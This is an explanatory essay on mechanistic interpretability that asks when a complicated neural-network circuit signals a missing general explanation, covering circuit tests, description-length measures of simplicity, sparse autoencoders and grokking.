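# When a complicated neural network circuit means that a general explanation is missing

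## What is a circuit, and what can make one look complicated?

Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Nobody writes that computation by hand. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Researchers who analyze a network often end up with a long list of parts and special cases. The network may really work like that, or there may be a shorter explanation that covers everything on the list.

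Adding two digits modulo 10 means adding them and keeping only the last digit, so 7 + 5 gives 2. One can write this operation as a table with 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, or as a one-line rule. Suppose a network has learned these sums and a researcher reports 100 separate facts about it. That report is a lookup table, which lists the output for each input without stating a rule. The report is correct if the network stored each sum separately, but if the network adds the digits, the researcher has missed the general explanation, the single mechanism that covers every case.

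### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers the calculation multiplies by. The numbers the network computes along the way for a particular input are its activations. The calculation runs through a series of layers, each working on what the earlier ones produced. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has a running list of activations, called the residual stream, which every layer adds to. The components that add to it are attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position separately. The individual units inside an MLP are its neurons.

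A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as "this name has occurred before". Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things rather than to a single feature. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap. For example, a network with only six neurons available for the ten digits would have to represent each digit by a combination of neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

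A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with their connections, that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit that the language model GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". A short procedure gives the right answer, "Mary": list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The circuit, however, has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Some heads detect the repeated name, some direct attention away from it, and some copy the remaining name to the output. Two heads make the right answer less likely. Eight "backup" heads copy the name only when researchers disable the heads that normally do so.

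Disabling parts in this way is called ablation. Researchers remove or overwrite part of the network's activity and see what changes. The crudest version sets activations to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts may depend on the average level of what they receive. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that the head is passing on a name but removes the information about which name it is.

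### Three tests of a circuit

Ablation can also be used to run a circuit alone, by overwriting everything outside it. Let M be the whole network, C the circuit, and F the average score on the task. In the GPT-2 study, F is the average difference between the network's logits for the right name and the wrong one, where logits are the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. The full network scores 3.56.

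Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs like the network:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

The 26 heads reached 87% of the full score, falling 0.46 short. This test rules out a circuit that leaves out something the behaviour needs, such as an account of the arithmetic network that contains only 60 of the 100 sums.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of what the network does. Imagine that the arithmetic network holds both a stored table and a working adder, and gives the right digit if either of them supplies it. (Wang and colleagues make the same point with two identical circuits in parallel.) The adder alone reproduces every answer, so faithfulness cannot reveal the table. Completeness requires the circuit and the network to stay alike under damage. For every set K of parts taken from the circuit,

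|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| should be small,

where "∖ K" means "with K knocked out". Let the circuit be the adder, and let K be the whole of it. Nothing is left of the circuit, yet the network goes on answering from its table, and the gap exposes the omission.

Minimality catches the opposite error, parts that do no work. For each part v of the circuit there must be some set K of other parts for which

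|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large.

Removing K first is necessary because parts of a circuit can be redundant. When a circuit contains both the table and the adder, removing one piece of the adder changes nothing, because the table still gives the answer. The effect of each piece of the adder shows up only after the table has been removed.

Every head in the GPT-2 circuit met the minimality test, though the weakest moved the score by only about 1%. The circuit passed the completeness test when the researchers picked K at random or removed whole groups of heads, but when they searched step by step for the K that gave the largest gap, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer, was more faithful, with a gap of only 0.1, but random choices of K were enough to show that it was incomplete.

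Later papers kept the names of the tests but changed the formulas. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses ratios, with the fully ablated network as the zero point, so that a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. Its completeness test knocks out the entire circuit at once. This is the single case K = C in the older definition, so the test is easier to pass. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), minimality is just the circuit's share of all the connections in the network. "Minimal" may therefore mean that a circuit has no idle parts or merely that it is small. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality, from a circuit with at least one indispensable component to the smallest faithful circuit. Even if no set of parts can be removed from a circuit without making it unfaithful, another faithful circuit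 may be smaller, and a sizeable network has too many candidates to search exhaustively.

The formulas also have faults. In *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, Niels and Iván constructed cases that show this. In some, removing components from an incomplete circuit makes it complete. In others, a circuit passes all three of Wang and colleagues' tests even though a smaller circuit inside it also passes them.

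In practice, a circuit's test results can also depend on what researchers substitute for the activity they remove. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how three language models of three to four billion parameters learn made-up labels from examples in a prompt, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. In one model, they kept 67 named heads at the final position and overwrote the others there. When they used averages over ordinary text as replacements, the named heads did no better than random heads or no heads at all. When they used activations from closely matched prompts, a slightly larger set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin, while random heads kept little or nothing. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that overwriting everything outside a circuit also changes the conditions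 in which the remaining parts operate, so faithfulness scores can be higher for the worse of two circuits of equal size.

According to Barez and colleagues, few circuits meet the ideal of being small, necessary and sufficient at once, and a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested six circuits from the literature against similar criteria. The circuits that people had built into a model by hand met the ideal, while those that researchers had discovered in trained models met it to varying degrees.

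The three tests compare a set of parts with the network, so even a perfect score does not settle whether the researcher's description of those parts is longer than it needs to be. In a network that stores sums, a circuit of 100 stored sums can pass all three tests. An adder can pass them too, and it passes just as well if the researcher describes it as 100 special cases.

### Four sources of complexity

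An account of a circuit can be long because the task is intricate, because the network performs it in an intricate way, because the researcher has divided the network into ill-suited parts, or because nobody has yet seen the pattern. An explanation is missing only in the last two cases.

A circuit can look complicated first because the task itself is complicated. If the 100 cells of the table held random digits instead of sums, no rule would generate them. A network that answered correctly would have to hold the digits in some form, and a full explanation of it would be about as long as the table. Much of what a language model has to learn, such as the capital of each country, looks more like this than like addition. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, observe that interpreting a model on a complex task is at least as hard as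 designing an algorithm for the task by hand. An essay in AI Frontiers, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, goes further, expressing doubt that anyone can explain a terabyte-sized model succinctly enough for people to grasp. However, that doubt is about whole models, and one behaviour can be far simpler than the model that contains it.

A network can be complicated even when its task is simple. It can learn addition modulo 10 by storing 100 sums or by combining several partly reliable methods, and a long description of that network would then be accurate. Gao and Gao describe a real case in the model Qwen3-4B, where about 90 attention heads look up the examples whose class matches the new sentence and copy their labels. None of these "readers" directly contributes more than 0.2 of the answer's 1.3 nats (a unit of log-probability), and the model can still do the task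 if any one of them is removed.

The readers do not seem to be just copies of one another. When Gao and Gao silenced seventeen of a group of twenty, the loss rose by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. Amplifying the other three fourfold only reduced that increase to 0.46 nats, so the silenced heads seem to carry information that the three lack. It is unknown why training spread the work this way. Gao and Gao also did not run Wang and colleagues' version of the minimality test, in which a head may prove necessary once others are removed. The algorithm they describe still has only two steps, matching the class and copying the label. A simple algorithm can thus take many components to implement, and Sun and Toneva cite earlier work in which larger models needed more components to carry out the same procedure.

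A description can also be long because it uses ill-suited parts. Suppose the two digits are written in binary, four bits each, and the description gives how each bit of the answer depends on the eight input bits. The lowest bit follows a simple pattern. The other three need many exceptions, even though the operation is still addition, because its rule concerns whole digits rather than bits. Superposition can lengthen descriptions of networks in the same way, because an account in terms of neurons may need many entries where an account in terms of features needs only one.

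OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that most neurons in ordinary networks seem to do many jobs, while networks trained to have few connections per neuron contain small, understandable circuits for simple behaviours. This is encouraging, but the sparse networks differ from ordinary ones, so their simple circuits do not prove that an ordinary network's circuits look complicated because of how we describe them. Neurons may also be a reasonable unit for describing circuits, if the claim in the title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* holds up.

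The number of parts in a circuit also depends on how we choose them. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply the philosophy of science to interpretability and point out that it is often unclear what counts as one entity. Ninety reader heads count as ninety parts, or as one if a population of heads counts as a part. Instead of counting parts, we can measure description length, the number of bits needed to write an explanation down.

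Lastly, a researcher may have chosen good parts and listed them correctly without noticing what connects them. In the table of sums, each row repeats the row above it, shifted by one place. Someone could copy all 100 entries correctly, one at a time, without noticing this. Research on learning from examples in a prompt was in a somewhat similar state before Gao and Gao. Other groups had separately described heads that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of a token, heads that carry a compact description of the task, a build-up of task information at the label tokens, and a bias towards recent labels. Gao and Gao fitted these findings into one process of storage and retrieval. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that good explanations compress observations by using regularities, and they list simplicity and unification (connecting separate observations) among the qualities that current methods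 often neglect.

### The minimal-mechanism assumption

Many researchers who see a long list suspect that something simpler explains it. Their working assumption, which we can call the "minimal-mechanism assumption", is that a network uses no more distinct mechanisms for a behaviour than the behaviour requires. This assumption has a weak form and a strong form.

The weak form of the assumption is a search strategy, in which a researcher looks for the rule first and settles for the table if the search fails. Lee Sharkey says something similar in an interview, AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), where he wants to describe a network using "as few objects as possible". His reason is that this breaks the network into simpler chunks that people can understand one by one. That reason is about explanations, and it would hold even if networks were untidy.

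The strong form is a claim about networks themselves. It predicts that a network which gets every sum right runs an adder, without a table alongside it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists similar but weaker "key assumptions" of the field, namely that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain the network's behaviour, and that a sparse subset of the network executes that algorithm. These are weaker because both could be true of a network that runs three simple algorithms where one would do. The paper's evidence includes pruning studies, which suggest that only a fraction of a network's neurons and connections are critical to its performance, but do not show whether that fraction works as a single mechanism.

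The backup heads in GPT-2 small count against the strong form, at least on a first reading. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the name, the margin fell by only 5%. They suspect the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that disables parts of the network at random and so favours networks with spare parts. Four of the eight backup heads closely resembled the regular ones, so a defender of the strong form could call them extra copies of one mechanism rather than extra mechanisms. The other four behaved differently before the knockout, so this reply doesn't account for them.

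Someone who holds the weak form will see a list of 100 sums as a reason to spend some more time looking for a general explanation, and they lose only that time if the search fails. But people who hold the strong form take the list itself as evidence of a mistake, so a correct table will still look wrong to them no matter how many tests it passes.

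## How is the simplicity of an explanation measured?

Both forms of the minimal-mechanism assumption require judging one explanation simpler than another. The one-line rule seems obviously simpler than the table of sums. It is harder to say whether an explanation with 26 attention heads is simpler than one with 400 neurons, or whether the rule is still simpler than the table once it needs twenty exceptions.

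### Three measures

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity. On each of them, lower is better.

Parsimony is the number of entities an explanation posits. It is hard to decide what counts as one entity, and the measure ignores how complicated each entity is. For example, an entire adder counts as one entity, and so does the single stored fact that 3 + 4 = 7.

Conciseness is measured by description length, in bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write the length of an explanation E as |E|_B because it depends on the background theory B that the reader already knows. One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question, so picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits.

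Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the explanation. The table of sums takes a lot of space to write out, but a program of a few lines can print it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. The rule is simpler than this table when measured by parsimony or conciseness, but the two have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity. A table of 100 random digits, by contrast, almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the table itself.

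Description length measures an explanation as written, while Kolmogorov complexity measures its shortest possible rewriting. A researcher who suspects that a general explanation is missing hopes for a large gap between the two. However, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every input, so in practice researchers count parts or bits.

### A rule and its exceptions

We can use the arithmetic network to see how counting bits works. Each answer is one of ten digits, so writing out all the answers in a fixed order costs

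100 × log₂ 10 ≈ 332 bits.

Let's assume that the rule "add the digits and keep only the last one" costs 50 bits. Suppose also that the network departs from the rule for some pairs of digits. For each exception we have to name the pair, which is one of 100 (6.6 bits), and the digit that the network gives (3.3 bits). That makes about 10 bits per exception, so the rule with n exceptions is shorter than the table as long as

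50 + 10n < 332,

which holds for up to 28 exceptions. A rule that fails in more than a quarter of cases can thus still give the shorter description.

The break-even point depends on our choices, though. We assumed that the rule takes 50 bits, and if it took 100, the limit would fall to 23 exceptions. A different way of listing the exceptions can raise the limit. We can go through the table in order and use one bit per cell to record whether the rule holds there, instead of naming each exceptional pair. That takes 100 bits, plus 3.3 bits for the digit in each exceptional cell. With the 50-bit rule included, the total stays below 332 bits for up to 54 exceptions. But if there are only five exceptions, this method takes 167 bits in total, while naming them takes 100.

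This calculation follows the minimum description length principle, which favours the model M of some data D that minimizes

L(D) = L(M) + L(D | M),

the length of the model plus the length of the data once the model is known. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, treat what the network computes as the data and the explanation as the model. L(M) is then the complexity of the explanation, and L(D | M) is the cost of correcting it wherever it departs from the network. Surprise accounting, a score that adds what an explanation had to assume or check to what it leaves unexplained, has the same two parts.

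Gauderis and colleagues first decide how faithful an explanation must be and then look for the least complex one that qualifies, instead of minimizing the sum. Researchers can do this because a network's weights describe it completely and without noise. In the arithmetic example, an explanation that must give 95 of the 100 answers correctly can leave out up to five exceptions, while one that must give all 100 has to include every exception, each of which adds to its complexity.

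The bits in this example describe only the network's outputs, which would be the same whether the network added the digits or had stored 100 correct sums. Gauderis and colleagues therefore require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does. The addition rule doesn't meet this requirement for a network that stores its sums, so it doesn't count as an explanation of that network, even if it is shorter than the table.

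### Explaining many facts together

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one of several "explanatory virtues", properties of an explanation that make it more likely to be true. Another is co-explanation. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the facts observed so far, and let P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) be the probability that explanation E gives to all of them together. Then

CoEx(E) = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ].

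Co-explanation is higher when an explanation connects the facts, so that learning some of them makes the others easier to predict. Take the explanation "the network adds the two digits and a fixed number we don't know, and keeps the last digit". Before we see any answers, each one is equally likely to be any digit, so the product in the denominator is (1/10)¹⁰⁰. But we can work out the fixed number from one answer, and then the other 99 answers, so the probability of all 100 together is 1/10. Co-explanation is then 99 × log₂ 10, or about 329 bits. It is zero for the explanation "the network stores an unrelated digit for each pair", because knowing one answer doesn't help us predict another.

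Unification is the same quantity averaged over the data we should expect if the explanation were true:

Unif(E) = 𝔼 log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ].

An explanation scores better on this measure for the connections it predicts, even before anyone checks whether they exist. In our example, the measure also gives 329 bits, because every value of the fixed number gives the same result.

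Neither formula gives an explanation a higher score for being short. Once an explanation gives every answer with certainty, all the probabilities are 1 and co-explanation is zero, whether it is the completed table or the plain rule. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite Wojtowicz and DeDeo's analysis, in which conspiracy theories connect a remarkable number of stray facts but need a lot of ad hoc reasoning to do so. A bad explanation can therefore score high for connecting facts.

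"Hard to vary" is a virtue that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation has it if no small edit would raise

hv(E) = log P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) − k(E),

where k is some measure of complexity. This rewards explanations in which every part contributes more accuracy than it costs in length. If k is description length, someone who has no explanation and guesses all 100 answers scores −332. The complete table also scores −332, because it predicts everything but costs 332 bits. A half-finished table comes out the same, so each entry buys exactly as much accuracy as it costs. The rule scores −50. Without the instruction to keep only the last digit, the rule would get 45 of the 100 sums wrong, and listing those as exceptions would cost far more than the instruction did.

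Of these virtues, Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuit analysis neglects co-explanation, unification and "nomologicity", the appeal to general laws. Researchers mostly study one circuit at a time. They do not favor explanations that share components across related tasks, and they have few principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier, are a partial exception, since there is evidence that models reuse them for many tasks.

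Ayonrinde and Jaburi reached this verdict by applying a rubric to whole methods, so it concerns how researchers work and does not measure any particular circuit. They rate compact proofs more highly, which turn an explanation into a formal guarantee about a network's accuracy. Still, the verdict points to a kind of missing explanation that the tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality cannot detect. Two circuits may each pass all three tests and still be instances of one mechanism, which researchers will not notice if they only study one circuit at a time.

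### When sparsity and description length disagree

The choice of measure matters in practice for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs the activations and by its sparsity, L₀, which is a count of entities: the average number of features active at once. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes using description length instead of sparsity.

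They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend who has the dictionary. For each active feature, the sender has to say which of the D features it is, which takes log₂ D bits, and how strongly it is active, which takes B bits. The description length for one token is therefore at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D).

A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active features, but each takes more bits to name. With an SAE on GPT-2 that has 25,000 features, 65 of them active at a time, describing each token takes 1,405 bits if each active feature's strength is given 7 bits. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

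At the other extreme, a dictionary could contain a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would be active at a time, so no dictionary could be sparser, but it would just be a lookup table. Ayonrinde and colleagues report that it needs 13,993 bits per token, although their formula gives about 2,006. The ordinary SAE needs the fewest bits with either figure, but the lower one makes its advantage over the lookup table much smaller. The SAE also captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the two alternatives reproduce them exactly.

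Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits, all to the same reconstruction error. The narrow dictionaries, which had many features active at once, contained small fragments of digits. The widest and sparsest contained features that looked like whole digits from the training set. An intermediate dictionary gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes shared by several digits. A researcher who looked only for sparsity would therefore have chosen the memorized digits over the more general strokes. However, the features were judged by eye, and the dataset is small and simple.

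The two measures also disagree about feature splitting, the breaking up of one feature into many narrow ones as the dictionary grows. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. They analyze the simplest possible case, with two features A and B that are each either present or absent. Let A be "this text is in French" and B "this text is about cooking". An SAE can use these two features, or it can split them into three that never occur together, namely French only, cooking only, and French cooking. If p_A, p_B and p_AB are the probabilities of A, of B and of both, then

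two features: L₀ = p_A + p_B, and DL = H(p_A) + H(p_B);

three features: L₀ = p_A + p_B − p_AB, and DL = H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB),

where H(p) is the average number of bits needed to report whether something of probability p has occurred. The split version always has the lower L₀, because a French recipe activates one feature instead of two.

Adding a separate feature for the combination of A and B shortens the description if they occur together often enough. Suppose that 10% of texts are French and 10% are about cooking. If the two properties are independent, two features take 0.938 bits and three take 0.954. If 8% of texts are both French and about cooking, the three features take only 0.685 bits, which is less than the two.

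Later work supports the complaint about sparsity. *C²R* (2026) proves, for an SAE with two features, that the usual sparsity constraints favour splitting and absorption even when a cleaner pair of features reconstructs the activations equally well. In absorption, a general feature stops responding to cases that a narrower feature detects. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), a feature for female names stops responding to "Lily" because another feature detects that name. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, which rise with dictionary width and sparsity. These rates are measured against directions found by supervised probes, so they are only as reliable as the probes.

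Ayonrinde and colleagues also suggested arranging features in a hierarchy, so that the sender reports "bird" only after reporting "animal". This always gives a shorter description than separate features for birds and for other animals, but sometimes only slightly. If 10% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, the description shrinks from 0.573 to 0.569 bits per token. The hierarchy is also less sparse, since a bird now activates two features. *Tree SAE* uses features arranged this way.

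A list of features may be long partly because the SAE was trained with a score that favors sparsity. Splitting features improves that score whether or not the network itself makes the same distinctions.

### Counting the connections in a circuit

People who study circuits mostly rely on parsimony, in the form of minimality, which means that a circuit has no idle parts. But removing any part has some effect, so they need a threshold below which a part counts as idle. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues (2024) proposed a statistical way to set this threshold. Their parts are connections between components, and they measure a connection's effect as the average absolute change in the circuit's score when they remove it.

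To measure the effect of an idle connection, they added a random path from input to output to the circuit and then removed one of the new connections. They did this 10,000 times for the two circuits from GPT-2 small and 1,000 times for the others. They counted a real connection as unnecessary if a test at the 5% significance level showed that its effect was larger than that of at most 90% of the random ones. A circuit failed if it had even one unnecessary connection.

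Two other strict tests were equivalence and independence. For equivalence, the circuit and the full network should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. For independence, the performance of the network without the circuit should be statistically unrelated to that of the full network.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from hand-written programs | pass | pass | pass |
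| Induction: continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Names: "John gave a drink to" | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than: "from the year 1973 to the year 19" | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring: the next variable name in a description of code | fail | fail | reported both ways |

According to the paper's main text, the docstring circuit passed the minimality test, but according to an appendix, fewer than half of the connections stood out from the random ones. The four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models all failed the equivalence test, and they beat the full network on only 3 to 24% of inputs.

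Shi and colleagues then removed connections one at a time, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the connections in the names circuit and about 50% in the greater-than circuit without making either less faithful. The greater-than circuit was already a simplified version of an earlier one, so even a simplified circuit can have twice as many connections as it needs.

Passing the minimality test is weaker evidence than failing it. A pass means only that the test found no unnecessary connection, and Shi and colleagues corrected for testing many connections at once, which made it harder to flag any one connection as unnecessary.

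The discovered circuits were still far from arbitrary, since the names and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Comparing how much damage removal did was less informative. When the replacement activations came from altered prompts, knocking out the entire model did less harm than knocking out either of these circuits alone. This did not happen when the replacements were zeros.

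The number of connections in a circuit measures the size of the implementation, not the length of the explanation, because trimming a fifth of the names circuit does not shorten the procedure it carries out.

### The choice of language

All of these figures depend on the language used. The rule for the sums is short because our language has words for adding and for the last digit of a number, which a language of binary digits and logical operations lacks. Kolmogorov complexity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them. That difference hardly matters for explanations of millions of bits, but a translator can easily be longer than a 50-bit rule.

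The language also has to suit the reader. Compressing the file of a written explanation would make it shorter, but nobody could read it. For this reason, Ayonrinde and colleagues accept only features that people can understand one at a time, so that an explanation of several features is the sum of their separate explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest a similar virtue, "local decodability", meaning that a reader can use one part of an explanation without decoding the rest.

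Gauderis and colleagues propose splitting the cost of an explanation in two. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to describe a model's components and the wiring between them. Interpretation complexity is the cost of explaining those components to a particular reader. Their sum is an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation in the reader's own terms. If we restructure a model into simpler parts without changing what it computes, the explanation improves only when

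the saving in representation complexity ≥ the increase in interpretation complexity.

A small classifier illustrates representation complexity. It takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colours. Describing each weight takes 8 bits, and describing each component or wire takes 16. Describing the model as one block of 256 weights takes 2,096 bits. Describing it as a shared component that feeds separate animal and colour parts takes 1,824 bits. Removing the unneeded link from the shared component to the colour part reduces this to 1,744 bits and separates the two tasks.

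According to Gauderis and colleagues, the exact number of bits assigned to each part matters less than the direction of the change. This holds for the last step, which removes both a wire and some weights, but the direction of the first step depends on the numbers chosen. At 64 bits per component or wire, the version with the shared component would take 2,304 bits, more than the 2,240 for the single block. At about 75 bits or more, the single block would be the shortest description, and a researcher who trusted the total would leave the model as a single block.

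Interpretation complexity is harder to measure because it depends on the reader's goals and prior knowledge. Gauderis and colleagues hope to avoid measuring it directly by choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to models whose parts are easier to interpret. They prove that, with such a code, any restructuring that shortens the description also improves the explanation. To argue that such codes should work, they rely on a conjecture that most of the important behaviour of a capable model is understandable to humans. But the code in their worked example is not of this kind, and designing one would first require knowing which parts people find easy to interpret. Kola Ayonrinde also co-wrote this paper, so the three main sources here for description length are not independent.

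## Why expect a simple explanation inside a trained network?

Anyone who holds the strong form of the minimal-mechanism assumption needs a reason to think that training leaves networks without unnecessary mechanisms. The most concrete reason comes from how networks behave on inputs that were not in their training data.

### Right answers to unseen sums

Researchers often train small networks on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. Suppose a network sees 30% of them in training, or 3,831, and afterwards gets all 12,769 right. A table of the seen sums would explain the first 3,831 answers, but it contains nothing about the other 8,938. If the network guessed those, each guess would have a 1 in 113 chance of being right, and the chance of getting them all right would be

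(1/113)^8,938 = 2^(−8,938 × log₂ 113) ≈ 2^(−61,000).

That is as unlikely as 61,000 coin tosses all landing heads, so a table of the seen sums can't be the whole explanation. The network must use a regularity that the seen and unseen sums share.

The explanation need not be a single rule. Order doesn't matter in addition, so a network that stored the seen sums and ignored order would also get about 30% of the unseen ones right. Getting the rest right would still be a coincidence of about 43,000 bits, but other partial regularities could account for it. Rohin Shah noticed a possible example in the comments under Pope's *Hypothesis* (2022), a forum post on how networks come to generalise. A network that Tom Lieberum had trained on modular addition got almost half of the held-out sums right by the time it had learned the training set. Shah remarked that this is about what one would expect from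 a network that had learned only that order doesn't matter.

Perfect answers, like a perfect faithfulness score, don't rule out a redundant table alongside an adder. They also don't show that people would recognise the rule. A procedure that took 10,000 bits to write down and resembled nothing in a textbook would also explain the perfect answers without coincidence, and it would still be shorter than the table of seen sums, which takes about 26,000 bits. Researchers found that networks trained on this task use a trigonometric rule, which is not how anyone adds by hand.

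### Weight decay and the cost of a table

Even if a network could keep a useless table, training might remove it. Most training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In its classic form, it adds a penalty to the prediction error, so that training minimizes

prediction error + α × ½‖θ‖²,

where θ is the list of all weights, ‖θ‖ is their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) and α sets the strength of the penalty. A mechanism that uses the same weights for many inputs then costs less than one that needs new weights for each input.

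Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to grokking in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. A network trained on modular addition often gets every training sum right early on but fails on the others, then much later, and quite suddenly, gets those right too. They propose that the network can form two kinds of circuit, one that memorises the training sums and one that works for all sums. Both give the right answers in training, but higher logits for those answers reduce the prediction error further, so training keeps raising them. Higher logits require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The circuit that gives higher logits for the same weight norm, which they call more "efficient", therefore ends up stronger. Grokking occurs when the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

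A memorising circuit needs more weight for nearly every sum added to the training set, while a general circuit already handles the new sums. So below some critical training set size, memorising should take less weight. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random answers, which the networks could only memorise, and compared them with networks that relied almost entirely on the general method. Unlike the general networks, the memorising ones needed a larger weight norm to reach a given logit as the training set grew. But the runs varied a lot, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than the general ones.

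Varma and colleagues then took networks that had learned all the sums and trained them further on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero. The subset size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay. These networks already had a working rule, and further training replaced it with a table. So weight decay favours whichever solution fits the current training data with the smallest weights, whether that is a general rule or a table.

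Varma and colleagues note that when a task has few possible inputs, even the complete set may be too small to make the general circuit more efficient than memorization. The 100 sums of two digits could be such a task, and a list of 100 stored sums might then be the correct explanation of the network that learned them.

Networks can also end up with a mixture of memorising and general circuits. In 200 runs with training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 sums, somewhat above the estimated critical size, at least six networks ended with middling accuracy on unseen sums, including one with 83%. Varma and colleagues think this happened because the two circuits were similarly efficient, though they guess that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

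A less efficient circuit may even survive indefinitely. In a simple network with κ layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ, so the squared norm of a circuit grows with its strength w as w^(2/κ). If κ is greater than 2, each further unit of strength adds less to the squared norm than the one before, and the total norm is smallest when one circuit has all the strength. If κ is less than 2, each further unit adds more, and the total norm is smallest when the network keeps both circuits, with the efficient one stronger. Varma and colleagues prove for a simplified model that either outcome is possible, depending on κ. Weight decay can therefore shrink a redundant table without removing it, which is less than the strong assumption requires.

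There is some independent evidence that grokking simplifies networks. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), citing DeMoss and colleagues, reports that internal complexity, measured by description length or a similar quantity, typically falls as the network groks.

It is less clear how far this extends beyond arithmetic. Grokking also happens without weight decay, though more slowly, and Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce the error, has an effect similar to that of weight decay. Their account also assumes that no circuits lie between the memorising and the general ones. But a language model has many circuits that each help with part of the task, such as spelling or grammar. None of them predicts the training data correctly by itself, so their "efficiency" is not well defined.

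### Does gradient descent merge special cases?

The hypothesis in Pope's post would apply much more widely. Gradient descent strengthens a circuit when the circuit helps produce a right answer, so a circuit that covers more training examples gets strengthened more often. Pope imagines a network that has memorised two sums with two separate attention heads. Only one example reinforces each head, and training on all the other examples tends to erode it. Both examples would reinforce a single head that handled both sums. Pope uses "general" to mean only that a circuit covers more of the training data, so the shared head counts as more general even though it doesn't implement addition.

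Pope expects narrow circuits to merge gradually into broader ones in this way. That would support the strong assumption, because a list of special cases would be a stage that networks pass through on the way to a general mechanism. However, he says he has not confirmed the hypothesis experimentally.

Shah objected that the merging could go only so far. If a memorising circuit gave every right answer with near certainty, almost no error would be left to change the weights, and the network would stay as it was unless something like weight decay changed it. Leftover special cases that cause no errors could therefore persist. Shah found gradual merging plausible for most networks, including language models, but not for grokking. He argued that in modular arithmetic there may be no partial solution between memorising and the full solution, so the network would have to find the full solution more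 or less at once.

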